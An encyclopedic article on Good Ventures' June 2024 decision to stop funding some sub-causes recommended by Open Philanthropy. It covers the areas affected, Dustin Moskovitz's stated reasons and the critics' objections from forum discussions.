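# Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal from some areas funded through Open Philanthropy

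## What Good Ventures decided in June 2024

Good Ventures is the charitable foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who left her job as a *Wall Street Journal* reporter in 2011 to start it, according to Good Ventures' *In the Media*. In June 2024 the foundation announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas and would not, by default, take on new causes. The change was small relative to its total giving, but it mattered because Good Ventures was the largest donor in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with given resources, and because many of the groups it stopped funding had no other funder of that size. Some of these groups belong to the rationalist community, which grew up around the forum LessWrong and focuses on reasoning well and on risks from advanced AI. The rationalist and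 EA communities overlap considerably in people and money.

### How a grant was made

Good Ventures has no full-time staff. It relies on GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and above all on Open Philanthropy, which picks promising fields, investigates possible grants within them and recommends the ones it likes. (Coefficient Giving (2025) is the same organisation, which changed its name that November.) Good Ventures then decided whether to pay for each recommended grant. Donor-advised funds, a sister advocacy organisation and other entities sometimes paid instead, but Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page lists Good Ventures as the most common source.

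Good Ventures is formally Open Philanthropy's client, but in practice the two were hard to tell apart. Tuna chairs both of Open Philanthropy's boards, Moskovitz sits on both, and the couple cover its running costs. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* describes the organisation as having worked for most of its history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, made a similar point in November 2024 while arguing with Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, under *lukeprog's Quick takes*. Habryka recalled that people used to say "Open Phil is funding X" when they meant that it had referred X to Good Ventures. This shorthand did no harm while the two organisations agreed, and Habryka said Good Ventures almost never turned a referral down.

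Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy, co-founded its predecessor, GiveWell Labs, with Holden Karnofsky. The project became independent of GiveWell in 2017. Berger became co-chief executive in 2021 and sole chief executive in July 2023. He has always insisted that Open Philanthropy is formally separate from Good Ventures. "We're not a foundation", Berger (2024) wrote that March in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, adding that Open Philanthropy does not ultimately control what happens to Tuna and Moskovitz's money. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) explained that the two were kept separate largely because Open Philanthropy had always hoped to advise many donors. It began doing so in earnest only in 2024, when donors other than Good Ventures still supplied only about 15% of the money it raised or directed.

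### What led up to it

Tuna and Moskovitz intend to give their fortune away within their lifetimes. That requires a very high yearly rate of giving, which Good Ventures calls "spend-down". Open Philanthropy had spent years trying to find enough good grants to reach that rate. By the time of Berger's March 2024 review, Open Philanthropy had, over two years, more than doubled its team to about 110 people, nearly doubled its annual giving to more than $750 million, and added five programme areas.

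Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Moskovitz held so much stock in Meta, Facebook's parent company. They later regained about half of the loss. Late in 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the Future Fund, through which FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become a major donor to work on global catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics and uncontrolled AI. Open Philanthropy had predicted that the fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to this work, a prediction Berger called very wrong in hindsight. Without the fund, Open Philanthropy's estimate of all future giving against such risks dropped by more than half.

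This left Good Ventures with fewer fellow funders than it had expected. Open Philanthropy took applications from Future Fund grantees who had lost their funding, and it planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it could find good enough grants.

The collapse also changed how some past grants looked. Berger regretted not objecting to one that helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford that critics could mock as an "effective altruist castle", and wanted a higher bar for anything that might look profligate and so harm the wider community. Berger also hoped for a little more independence from EA, "a community and brand that we can't — and don't want to — control".

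In a short passage that in retrospect is the most telling in the review, Berger reported that Tuna and Moskovitz had become more engaged, Tuna especially. Some decisions that staff would recently have made alone "will now reflect input from Cari and Dustin". Berger presented this as a return to the organisation's early days, when getting a grant approved meant emailing Tuna, and expected the couple to continue showing staff a welcome degree of deference. The review came eleven weeks before the announcement, but it did not warn grantees that whole lines of work might lose their funding. Its plans for the year even included choosing a new programme in global health and wellbeing.

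### The statement

Good Ventures began by saying that it generally planned to keep increasing its grants in its existing focus areas. A focus area is a whole programme, such as farm animal welfare, and a sub-cause is one line of work within it, such as the welfare of farmed shrimp. The foundation was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It had already told the grantees immediately affected. It apologised to them and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

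Good Ventures said its leaders were stretched too thin. Each new cause and sub-cause took "significant time and energy" from them, which they had not allowed for when they planned the expansion. For the near term they wanted fewer strategies, ones on which they "feel more bought in". That phrase may point to a lack of conviction as well as a lack of time, and the two problems call for different remedies. Moskovitz discussed this in much more detail on the Effective Altruism Forum in the days that followed. Good Ventures did not cite a shortage of money, and it expected to give more each year.

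Good Ventures also ruled out new causes for the near term "by default", which left room for exceptions. By March 2025, Open Philanthropy was about to name the head of a new programme on economic growth in poorer countries, with at least $30 million to direct over three years. Another donor, the Livelihood Impact Fund, had agreed to contribute.

Good Ventures said plainly that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. It accepted that it was "very likely" passing up significant opportunities for impact, and hoped that other donors would fund some of them. It is unusual for a foundation to concede that its advisers' case for work it has just stopped funding may well have been right.

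When a forum reader asked whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective, Berger confirmed that the withdrawal was Good Ventures' decision and said "it wasn't a place where GV was deferring to OP". One anonymous commenter, citing conversations with people who dealt with Open Philanthropy's leadership, suspected that some of those leaders did not want to support the dropped areas either. Nobody has produced evidence for this, and both organisations' public statements suggest otherwise.

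### How much money

Good Ventures' figure of "less than" five per cent referred to its own grantmaking. In 2023 it paid for $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended, plus about $4 million of others, and five per cent of that total is about $29 million. Open Philanthropy gave more than $750 million that year, and five per cent of that is about $37.5 million. Both results are upper limits, and nobody outside the foundation knows how far below them the true sum lies.

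The percentage also depends on what goes into the total. Of the $575 million, $155 million went to charities that GiveWell had picked, for things like malaria prevention, and none of the areas that anyone has named as affected are among them. Without that money, $29 million would be about 7% of the rest. A cut within the limit of 10% per focus area can still be large for a single group. A foundation can stop all of its spending on shrimp and insects and cut only a small part of a farm animal programme that mainly funds work on chickens, pigs and fish, but a group that works only on shrimp may lose most of its budget.

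A forum reader worried that Good Ventures was cutting animal work to pay for AI. A reply in the same thread explained that the farm animal welfare budget was not changing, and that the programme would redirect whatever it no longer spent on the dropped sub-causes to its other strategies.

### What Open Philanthropy added

Berger shared the statement with the EA community on 14 June 2024, in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, and added Open Philanthropy's commentary. He began by apologising to the affected grantees for the "negative surprise" and for Open Philanthropy's failure to anticipate it. He stressed that the two organisations remained "deeply aligned" and that Good Ventures had no plans to leave any focus area entirely in the near term.

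For grantees who had received no bad news, the most important change was that Open Philanthropy would now set a higher bar for recommending any grant that might draw on Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth". Moskovitz also uses this word for the non-financial demands on a funder (time, attention, energy, stress and political influence). A grant in a surviving area could now be rejected because Good Ventures would find it tiresome to be responsible for, however cost-effective the staff thought it. Berger acknowledged that programme staff would face more constraints, and concluded that the best unfunded opportunities would look better to other donors than before.

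An early sign of the new rule's effect was Open Philanthropy's decision to move its funding for university EA groups elsewhere. Among other reasons, *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* said that funding these groups well takes an unusual amount of energy, and that the move fitted Good Ventures' interest in a smaller set of less demanding strategies.

Berger also called this heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk", especially in work on catastrophic risks. More donors would make the funding steadier because losing any one of them would do less harm. They would also reduce the time and energy that Good Ventures had to spend as the disproportionately large funder, making it less likely to want to leave. Open Philanthropy's long-term plan had been to reach Good Ventures' spending targets first and serve other philanthropists afterwards, but the June decision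 brought the second stage forward. Open Philanthropy was already looking for someone to lead its partnerships work, and Berger invited anyone with more than $1 million a year to give to new cause areas to get in touch.

### Which areas were affected

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of what Good Ventures would stop funding. The forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift* pointed this out a few months later, and no official list has surfaced since. This was partly a choice, because Moskovitz told forum readers that he was not going to detail specific decisions. Outsiders therefore rely on scattered remarks, some of which are much better evidence than others.

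Berger's post named only one area that Good Ventures did not plan to fund, which was research on the moral status of digital minds (AI systems or simulated minds whose interests might matter). Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore this area, which Good Ventures had not yet entered.

The foundation's grants database documents its withdrawal from wild animal welfare. The entry *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* records a $200,000 "exit grant" paid in July 2024. An exit grant is a final payment meant to give an organisation time to replace a departing funder.

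Invertebrates come next. A commenter under Berger's post listed "all invertebrate welfare (including farmed shrimp)", together with wild animals, digital minds and gene editing. Another reader asked for the source, and none appears. But Moskovitz, in the same discussion, gave insect welfare as an example of work for which he lacked conviction, and an answer from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in the later thread on lost funding, reported that Good Ventures had left both farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Those two fields had supported much of its work over the previous eighteen months, so it was in a position to know. (The same answer blamed the new approach for a loss of money for digital sentience too, but called that estimate speculative.)

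Habryka reported that the rationalist community was on the list, under the category "rationality community building". He said that Lightcone could no longer receive Good Ventures money through Open Philanthropy, which he had been told directly as an affected grantee. Moskovitz did not deny this in his reply, and said that he no longer wanted to be responsible for that community. Habryka also argued that the policy worked more as a blacklist of associations than as a choice of topics, but this claim is more contested.

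Muehlhauser confirmed in November 2024 that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He called the boundaries fuzzy and rejected the stronger rumour that the foundation would not fund anything even slightly right of centre. He said the foundation had indicated its position "some time ago", so this may or may not have been part of the June decision.

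The fullest outside list is that of Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had just helped to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a rival source of money for work on existential risk, and so had seen who was short. The list covers only work related to AI, and Todd, not the foundation, drew up its four categories:

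- many of the think tanks that lean Republican, the Foundation for American Innovation among them
- questions that would remain even if AI systems were aligned, for instance whether they are sentient and how to regulate explosive economic growth
- rationalist groups, among them Lightcone with its forum LessWrong, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
- programmes that introduce high-school students to these subjects, with the organisation Non-Trivial as the example

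Todd is the only source for the last of these. The evidence for including gene editing is weaker still. It appears in the unsourced comment and in a later list by Habryka, which calls it human genetic engineering and reproductive technology, but neither identifies a grant that ended.

When Good Ventures partly reopened to recommendations in October 2025, Berger wrote that it was "now open" to those on digital minds, and to a wider range in right-of-centre AI policy and a couple of smaller fields such as futurism. This gave some official confirmation of the earlier restrictions, since it implied that Good Ventures had not been open to these recommendations before.

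## Why Moskovitz said he was withdrawing

Good Ventures' statement explained the withdrawal briefly. Moskovitz gave many more reasons in the comments under Berger's post, where he spent hours answering grantees, critics and sympathisers. He wrote quickly, in reply to whatever people asked, and mostly spoke for himself, so Tuna's reasons may have been different. He repeatedly said that his energy was scarcer than his money, that he felt responsible for the money's effects, that he disagreed with the rationalists about whom to welcome, and that he had already tried being selective and found that it didn't work.

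### Money was not the scarce resource

Moskovitz wrote that while Good Ventures was expanding, "the capital felt ~infinite" and everyone assumed that the other inputs were too. In fact, he wrote, bandwidth was "more finite than capital". A small grant costs a billionaire almost nothing, but someone still has to decide on it, persuade others that it makes sense and defend it when it goes wrong. Each new sub-cause adds more of this work, however large the fortune.

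Moskovitz gave two examples of such burdens. The first was the couple's national political work in 2024, which made him anxious about retribution. He called it "a stressful side hustle", admitted that it was arguably not EA at all, and had hoped not to have to do it again, but he put up with the stress because he believed in the work. The second was insect welfare, where he worried that the money would do more good for chickens, cows or pigs. He had thought about this for a long time and considered himself persuadable, but nobody had persuaded him yet, and he wanted someone who "actually feels strongly about that" to take over. The sums were small, but farm animal welfare kept producing more small areas like it, and he had "deferred for a really long time, until it became too much".

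Moskovitz told Habryka that he made cuts where he had low conviction and saw the "highest pain potential". He could keep funding a painful cause if he believed in it strongly enough, which is why work on AI risk survived despite drawing far more hostile press than work on shrimp welfare.

The insect example doesn't fit Moskovitz's argument well, though. He offered it as a non-monetary cost, but money that goes to insects instead of chickens is a monetary cost, and the underlying disagreement is about which animals to help. One reader had already complained that "limited capacity" sounded like a euphemism and asked why Good Ventures didn't just admit to not being "bought in". The example suggests that this reader was at least partly right. Moskovitz would answer that his limited capacity and his doubts were connected, since he put some energy into nearly every cause and found this harder to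 do for those he doubted.

Another commenter was puzzled that Good Ventures could delegate so much of its work to Open Philanthropy but not these burdens. One reason is that people tend to blame whoever owns the money, no matter who handled the grant. Moskovitz also thought that the owner should bear some of that blame.

### Paying for the platform

Moskovitz wrote to Habryka that he wanted "agency over our grants." He complained that everyone else had framed the debate as one about reputation, while he cared about what he was responsible for. He no longer wanted to wake up to find "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" and then discover that he had paid for it.

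Many effective altruists think about grants differently. They would usually ask what a grant can be expected to achieve, and weigh an objectionable speaker at a grantee's venue against the good the venue does. For Moskovitz, having paid for such a venue mattered in itself. One commenter suggested that he was reasoning as a virtue ethicist, someone who cares about acting well and answering for what he does, rather than as a utilitarian, who adds up consequences. Moskovitz replied that whether he endorsed a grant explained some of the decision but not all of it. He told Habryka that he had long accepted that he would not live up to Habryka's values, and was "only trying to get back into integrity with my own".

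I find it hard to fault anyone for not wanting to pay for speech they loathe.

It is hard to say where such responsibility ends. A donor to a conference centre indirectly helps pay for every speaker a tenant invites, and Habryka answered that a forum that works properly will nearly always host people its creators despise. The principle, applied as broadly as Moskovitz applied it, makes almost any open venue hard to fund.

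### Decoupling, and the Manifest inference

Moskovitz thought the people he loathed had got in because rationalists have a norm of "decoupling", which means judging a claim or a person's work on one subject apart from that person's other views and associations. For example, a rationalist will often listen to someone with repellent politics about forecasting, because that person may still be right about it.

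Moskovitz said he agreed with the spirit of following arguments wherever they lead, but not with how the community practised it, which over time had come to look to him like "a kind of purity test". In his view, the community welcomed people with the most fringe opinions as long as they held at least one view that was both contrarian and true. He wanted to concentrate on the true contrarian views he thought most important. He said that if rationalists wanted "carte blanche", they should find funders who sincerely believed in decoupling.

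Habryka rejected this description. He said he wanted Lightcone judged on its effect on AI risk, which was hardly carte blanche, and that refusing to dismiss someone is very different from bringing them "into the fold". Another commenter thought LessWrong was about as edgy as the EA Forum, and asked who these fringe people were. Moskovitz replied that rationalists were "the force that actively makes room for it", even in spaces where they were guests. He cited an unnamed forum post from the previous week as "a frankly stark example". He wrote that he could not choose the EA community's norms, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

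Many readers concluded that he was talking about Manifest, a conference on prediction markets held in June 2024 at Lighthaven, Lightcone's venue in Berkeley. Critics had accused some of its speakers of racism. The commenter Moskovitz was answering had already mentioned the conference and one of its speakers, the writer Richard Hanania, and had argued that Manifest was no more a rationalist event than an EA one. By December 2025, another forum user was describing an "impression" that Moskovitz had left because of racism and that the conference had been the last straw.

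That is an inference, and Moskovitz's own words support only part of it. In the exchange he did not name Manifest or any speaker, and he did not mention race. Given the context, he probably had the conference in mind as an example, but it is much less likely to have caused the withdrawal. Good Ventures had already told the first affected grantees by 14 June, and a quarrel over conference speakers cannot explain why it also stopped funding work on shrimp and wild animals. His remark that he did not want to wake up to such news "anymore" also suggests that he had done so before.

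The same commenter believed that most of Manifest's money had come through Open Philanthropy, and gave this as a reason not to blame the rationalists. If so, this rather helps Moskovitz's case, because it means he did pay for the platform.

### Why he stopped choosing case by case

Habryka proposed that Good Ventures could let Open Philanthropy decide whether Lightcone's work reduced AI risk, or that Moskovitz could evaluate it himself if he had the time. Moskovitz answered that whether he had the time was "precisely the problem".

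Moskovitz said he first tried "to take a scalpel to the problem" by removing particular grants and keeping the rest. This failed because he could not predict well enough, when he approved a grant, whether he would later object to its results. He could not know everyone in the community, and he had disliked the outcomes too often "to trust by default". He added that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement either, a much blunter assessment than Berger's description of the two organisations as "deeply aligned".

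Picking grants one at a time works only if a funder can see the warning signs beforehand. Otherwise, the funder must either accept an occasional result that he hates or give up the whole category, including the good grants. Moskovitz gave up the category, preferring "to leave potential value on the table". He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely each one is). This was a striking position for the largest donor in a movement built around finding grants with high expected value. It also meant that evidence of a group's impact, however good, could not have changed his mind by itself.

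The two did settle a smaller dispute over Habryka's description of the policy as a blacklist. Moskovitz took this as an accusation of lying, because Good Ventures had presented the change as a reduction in the number of areas. He then explained that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". Habryka found that summary reasonable and said he had not meant to accuse anyone of lying, but he still thought the original announcement should have made the point more clearly.

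A rule this broad also affects people it doesn't cover, because staff and grantees who are unsure of its limits may avoid work that it allows. Moskovitz accepted Habryka's report that his decisions were having "a chilling effect". He said he had not intended this and would try to reduce it.

When a commenter remarked that some people took Open Philanthropy's priorities far too seriously as a settled verdict, Moskovitz linked to his February 2024 essay, *Works in Progress: The Long Journey to Doing Good Better*, which he said set out his views on confidence at length. Good Ventures' *Speaking & Writing* describes the essay as a reflection on fifteen years of philanthropy, in which he came to see doing good as "less about finding perfect answers and more about embracing uncertainty and humility". He made a similar point about his critics in the comments, writing that there was no objective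 "view from EA" for him to defy, only a jumble of opinions, personalities and accidents of history.

That is a fair reply to anyone who treats Open Philanthropy's rankings as the truth, but uncertainty does not obviously favour funding fewer causes. A donor who is unsure whether insects matter could just as well hedge by giving a little money to insect welfare, which is roughly what Good Ventures had been doing. Moskovitz's uncertainty therefore doesn't justify withdrawing without his further claim that each small hedge uses up energy he doesn't have.

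### How much of it was about reputation

Early in the discussion, Habryka offered two guesses. One was that "limited capacity" really meant that Moskovitz and Tuna did not value the work and Open Philanthropy had no time to convince them. The other was that the couple had strong opinions about anything that might harm their public reputation or was "generally 'weird' in a way that might impose more costs" on them. Moskovitz replied that he generally believed the areas were all valuable, at least in expectation. He called the second guess "basically right", but added that the costs also fell on the EA movement and its brand.

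Readers took this as an admission that the withdrawal was entirely about public relations, and Moskovitz retracted the remark. He explained that he had read the words after "or" as extending the guess beyond reputation, and had been pleased to see that. Later comments convinced him that Habryka had meant only "PR risk" and that he had been wrong to agree. Habryka said that he had meant something broader too. Moskovitz's amended position was that PR risk is "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and that reputation was one concern among several. By then exasperated, he asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing him, and said that it had probably been a mistake to speak up at all.

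His examples only partly support his claim. Neither the fear of political retribution nor his doubts about insects are about reputation in any usual sense. Moskovitz later clarified that by reducing his "attack surface" he meant reducing attacks from effective altruists who wanted to argue over every boundary, in public and in his private messages. He would not explain individual decisions for the same reason, as each explanation gave people more to dispute.

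His case against funding work on digital minds, on the other hand, was almost entirely about public perception. He argued that such work encourages people to think AI safety is about machines waking up and turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films, when that is only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe. He later stressed that he had not meant to argue against the work itself and that he counted digital minds "within the circle of moral concern". He wanted another funder to support the work and explain it.

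Threats to reputation also add to the other burdens. When people blame a funder for something, the funder has to spend time answering them, loses sleep over it and may lose political influence. Moskovitz could truthfully say that he was protecting his time and energy even where threats to his reputation were using them up. His amended position is therefore believable, but it does not make reputation a minor concern.

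Some evidence counts against the theory that Moskovitz was concerned only with his image. One commenter observed that nearly all of the past year's bad press about EA had concerned areas that Good Ventures was keeping, above all AI risk, while the abandoned areas had drawn very little. A donor concerned only with his image would have dropped AI first. Moskovitz agreed that plenty of negative attention would continue and said that he came from the "less is less" school of PR. Anonymous giving, which a reader suggested when Lightcone appealed for donations at the end of 2024, is another test of the theory. Anonymity might protect Moskovitz's name, but he would still have paid for the platform, and another reader doubted that it would help Lightcone because Moskovitz also disliked the work.

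Habryka has continued to describe reputation as the main reason. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a May 2025 podcast episode co-hosted by Elizabeth Van Nostrand, he claimed that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. From then on, he said, a project had to be obviously safe, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned listeners that the episode was "pretty one sided".

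### Could he have given the money to someone else to spend?

A commenter suggested that Good Ventures give one large sum to a legally independent grantmaker and let it decide what to fund. If the grantmaker funded something strange, Moskovitz could truthfully say that he had no control over the decision.

Moskovitz had once proposed this himself. His team told him "politely and quite correctly" that it was naive to expect critics to accept that answer, because the world would hold the couple responsible for anything downstream of their money, whoever made the decisions in between. He gave the example of Chesa Boudin, a district attorney of San Francisco who lost a recall vote in 2022. Many people in the city disliked the couple for supposedly supporting Boudin. But Moskovitz had not voted for him, and the only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported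 Boudin. A statement from the couple explaining this helped only "a little on the margin".

The story shows convincingly that donors can be blamed for grants several steps removed from them. Habryka agreed that Good Ventures would still be held responsible for whatever an endowment funded, and he disliked the idea of adding layers between a donor and a grant just to hide the association. But he thought an endowment would have created a second, independent funder, which Moskovitz said he wanted. On altruistic grounds, Habryka considered the risk to the couple's reputation a poor reason to refuse, although he added that it was their money.

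Moskovitz never really answered that point. An endowment would have spared him most of the work of deciding on grants, so his complaint about limited time and attention is an argument for one. But an endowment could not relieve him of blame, or of his own sense of having paid for what was funded. He said he was sympathetic to the idea and might return to it in some years if it proved impossible to attract a real plurality of funders.

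### Readers who thought it was healthy

Some commenters became more comfortable with the decision during the discussion. One wrote that the news had first felt like something going wrong, but that after reading Moskovitz's explanations it looked more like "a step towards things working as they should". This commenter argued that work ought to have backers who believe in it wholeheartedly, and that finding an area a constant headache is a legitimate obstacle to that. The commenter thought the best projects would probably find people who believed in them more, but worried that some great projects would get hurt along the way.

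An anonymous critic of Open Philanthropy regretted the loss of several areas but called Moskovitz's wish not to fund people he loathed "eminently reasonable". The critic faulted Open Philanthropy for seeming unable to continue the work after Good Ventures withdrew.

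## The case against the withdrawal

Critics argued that the cuts would damage things Moskovitz and Tuna still cared about, such as work on AI risk and the supply of other donors. They also argued that Good Ventures had handled its exit badly. Hardly anyone denied that the couple could spend their own money as they liked. Habryka made most of the critics' arguments, in the comments under Berger's post. He had an obvious stake, and some of his evidence was a private email that nobody else could check, but Moskovitz accepted more of his account than one might expect.

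### A blacklist or a shorter list

Habryka said that Good Ventures' description of a move to fewer areas did not match the email he had received or what he had heard from others. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures was still funding, and he thought its effect on thousands of people in that field was undeniable. A funder that was only dropping topics would have had no reason to drop Lightcone, so he concluded that the foundation was "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" among people who shared its aims. He considered excluding a whole community extreme, and rare even among ordinary philanthropists. Habryka also said that if Moskovitz was right about the rationalists' faults, those faults would show up as a lack of impact.

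Habryka made a similar argument about digital minds. The people he knew in that field had gone into it because of how they expected AI to develop, and their findings could affect technical choices about how to keep AI systems under control. He thought AI risk was too complicated for a funder to fix in advance which conclusions people may reach. Another reader gave an example: developers might one day pay AI systems to reveal that they are misaligned, which would require knowing what, if anything, those systems want. (A third doubted that an AI would believe the offer, since developers could fake such a deal more easily than they could honour it.)

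Moskovitz conceded much of this with his remark about "broad strokes". He saw excluding a whole community as a practical shortcut rather than a verdict on anyone's conclusions, but an excluded grantee would notice little difference. The restriction on right-of-centre AI policy also fits Habryka's description, because Good Ventures still funded AI policy but excluded part of it for its politics. "Blacklist" is a poor word for the cuts to shrimp and wild animal work, though, because Good Ventures dropped these as ordinary sub-causes.

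Habryka also doubted that Moskovitz had to defend every grant. He argued that if the world tolerates billionaires who spend fortunes on yachts, it can surely tolerate ones who don't explain all their giving. He thought retreating would show critics that reputational threats work, and would make Moskovitz's life more unpleasant overall. The Boudin story counts against the yacht argument, since San Franciscans held a distant grant against the couple even after they had explained it. People may also judge a grant more harshly than a yacht because a grant is meant to change how other people live.

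### Strange ideas and rich donors

Habryka also thought the cuts would cost the movement money. He argued that a large share of the movement's other funding existed because of the strange work that Good Ventures was now dropping. He named three donors: Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund; Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur.

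When Moskovitz asked him to explain, Habryka listed what he believed had drawn them in. The list included the Future of Humanity Institute (an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024), LessWrong, MIRI and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It also included open-ended research on neglected questions, such as wild animal suffering and macrostrategy, the study of how present choices might affect the very long-run future. His example of macrostrategy was *Eternity in Six Hours*, a paper on how a civilisation could spread between galaxies. Open Philanthropy had supported some of this work. Without it, Habryka expected both talented people and donors to lose interest.

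Moskovitz found it "pretty counterintuitive" that the three would have stayed away if not for Open Philanthropy. He suspected the opposite, having seen the movement become less appealing to other funders as Good Ventures expanded into more areas. He thought a different approach could have built a much larger coalition. He suggested that Habryka treat the episode as evidence of how these ideas strike people whose support he might want, instead of concluding that those people were wrong. Habryka agreed that some update of that kind was appropriate.

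Neither Habryka nor Moskovitz offered much evidence. Habryka's story was plausible, but he quoted none of the three donors on what had motivated them. Moskovitz named no donor, apart from himself, whom the strangeness had put off. They were also arguing about slightly different claims. Habryka mainly claimed that the work had attracted the donors, while Moskovitz was answering the claim that Open Philanthropy's money had. Both could be right if the donors came for ideas that would have flourished without Open Philanthropy. The cuts would then do less damage than Habryka feared, if somebody else kept the work going.

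Another reader doubted that spreading the strange work among more funders would protect the movement's image, because other donors might well be less careful about public relations than Good Ventures. FTX's money had flowed quickly into things that made EA look bad, and news articles called Lighthaven an EA venue regardless of who paid for it. Moskovitz replied only that spreading risks across funders "mitigates some of them, some of the time". This modest claim is a better reason for Good Ventures to leave than for the movement to welcome its departure.

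### What the staff could still recommend

Berger was reluctant to say how much the decision would constrain his staff. He pointed out that they had never made the final decision on grants, because every grant went through a review. They would now face "somewhat more constraints", and he expected them to disagree about how serious these were.

Habryka answered that he was confident staff would say in a survey that they could no longer make a non-trivial part of their most valuable grants, which he called a huge shift. Berger replied that he certainly agreed with "non-trivial" and that "huge" was a judgement call. Moskovitz objected that the question could not be separated from the lack of other donors, since staff could refer the grants to another funder if they had one. Habryka accepted this in principle but doubted that the donors Open Philanthropy was then talking to would make enough difference.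 He offered to bet on the results of a staff survey, but nobody in the discussion took the bet.

For an organisation that exists to find the most effective grants, "non-trivial" is already a large admission.

Habryka was also worried about grants that the new policy did not forbid. Grantmakers who are unsure what is allowed, and who rarely get to speak to the person who set the limits, will tend to avoid anything close to them. He expected this to discourage careful thinking even in global health, where he believed the direct effects were smaller. Berger had announced a higher bar for grants that drew on Good Ventures' bandwidth, which made the worry more credible because nobody can measure in advance how much stress a grant will cause the funder.

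Moskovitz did not work in the staff's office, so he relied on Habryka's reading of them when he acknowledged a chilling effect. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had been fired over any of this, and that many of the staff agreed with Habryka rather than with him. The evidence for the effect is therefore second-hand, but Moskovitz found it believable even though he had the most reason to dispute it.

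### Animals and the uses of weirdness

A commenter who cared mainly about animals argued that effective altruism's best work for animals came from its tolerance of odd ideas. The commenter thought the most cost-effective project at the time was stunning shrimp before slaughter, which could attract money only because effective altruists had once been willing to take such ideas seriously. Corporate campaigns for chickens, by contrast, were under way before EA money arrived. The commenter thought the movement would have missed most of its valuable progress if it had worried about public relations between 2010 and 2021.

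The commenter's other example was Wild Animal Initiative, which studies the welfare of wild animals. Early arguments for such work sounded alarming, but outsiders who come across the organisation now see an ordinary scientific research group. On this account, a funder who avoids strange ideas will miss the ones that later become respectable.

Another reader replied that weirdness and bad publicity are different things, since buying Wytham Abbey was not weird at all but looked terrible. This reader also asked to see the hostile articles about shrimp or wild animals. The first commenter had none to offer, but said that people perceived these areas as risky even though they had not caused trouble so far. This fits an observation elsewhere in the discussion that most of the recent bad press concerned areas that were keeping their funding.

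The argument works well against a funder who fears ridicule, but less well against Moskovitz's doubt that insects were the best use of the money. To answer him, the critics would have had to compare results per dollar, but in this discussion they mostly argued from history.

### No list and little notice

Many readers had no strong view on the cuts but disliked how Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy had handled them. They asked for a list of the affected areas, which other funders, small donors and people thinking of founding an organisation could have used. One reader pointed out that Berger had invited donors to get in touch about digital minds but had not mentioned invertebrates or wild animals, so a donor who wanted to help those animals would not know that help was needed. Another asked whether staff would publish the grants they would otherwise have recommended, because he and others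 might fund them.

Moskovitz defended his silence by describing the attitude in EA communities as "give an inch, fight a mile". That is a good reason not to explain each decision in public, but a weaker reason to withhold the names of the areas, since Good Ventures said it hoped other donors would step in. A list would have started arguments about exactly what it covered, but people had those arguments anyway, based on rumour.

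Open Philanthropy faced a more general complaint about its candour. One sympathetic commenter remembered it trying hard to be straightforward, but now found its public statements carefully crafted to be defensible "while only saying true things". The commenter did not know what constraints the staff were under, and did not include Moskovitz in the criticism because his comments seemed frank and helpful. Another reader had asked Berger three months earlier for concrete examples of how Tuna and Moskovitz influenced grants, and had received no answer.

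The same thing happened that November, when Muehlhauser, who posts on the forum as lukeprog, set out to correct misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's grants. A reader noticed that his remarks on right-of-centre policy work left out Good Ventures, and asked whether the omission meant anything. It did, because Good Ventures had ruled out some of that work.

Defenders thought the critics were asking too much. One said that in most movements the main funder would never spend hours answering complaints, and that hostile outsiders could twist anything he wrote.

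A reader who noticed Berger's apology for the "negative surprise" worried about the speed of the exit. The reader accepted that past grants do not bind a funder forever, but argued that a large funder helps create its grantees' position and owes them patience when it leaves for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. The reader compared the situation to mass layoffs, for which American rules require more notice because many people then look for the same kind of job at once. When a dominant funder leaves a field, its grantees all approach the same few donors. Berger's post gave no timetable. New York University's wild animal programme received an exit grant, so at least one grantee got some time to adjust, but it is not clear from this how the others fared.

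### The podcast of 2025

Habryka restated his case the following spring in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), the podcast episode that Van Nostrand hosted with Timothy Telleen-Lawton. The hosts said that nobody involved, including Habryka, was happy about how one-sided it was. Open Philanthropy had declined their invitation to record its own episode but sent a written response, which they read aloud at the end of Habryka's episode and linked from its page. They also offered a separate episode to anyone who wanted to argue with Habryka.

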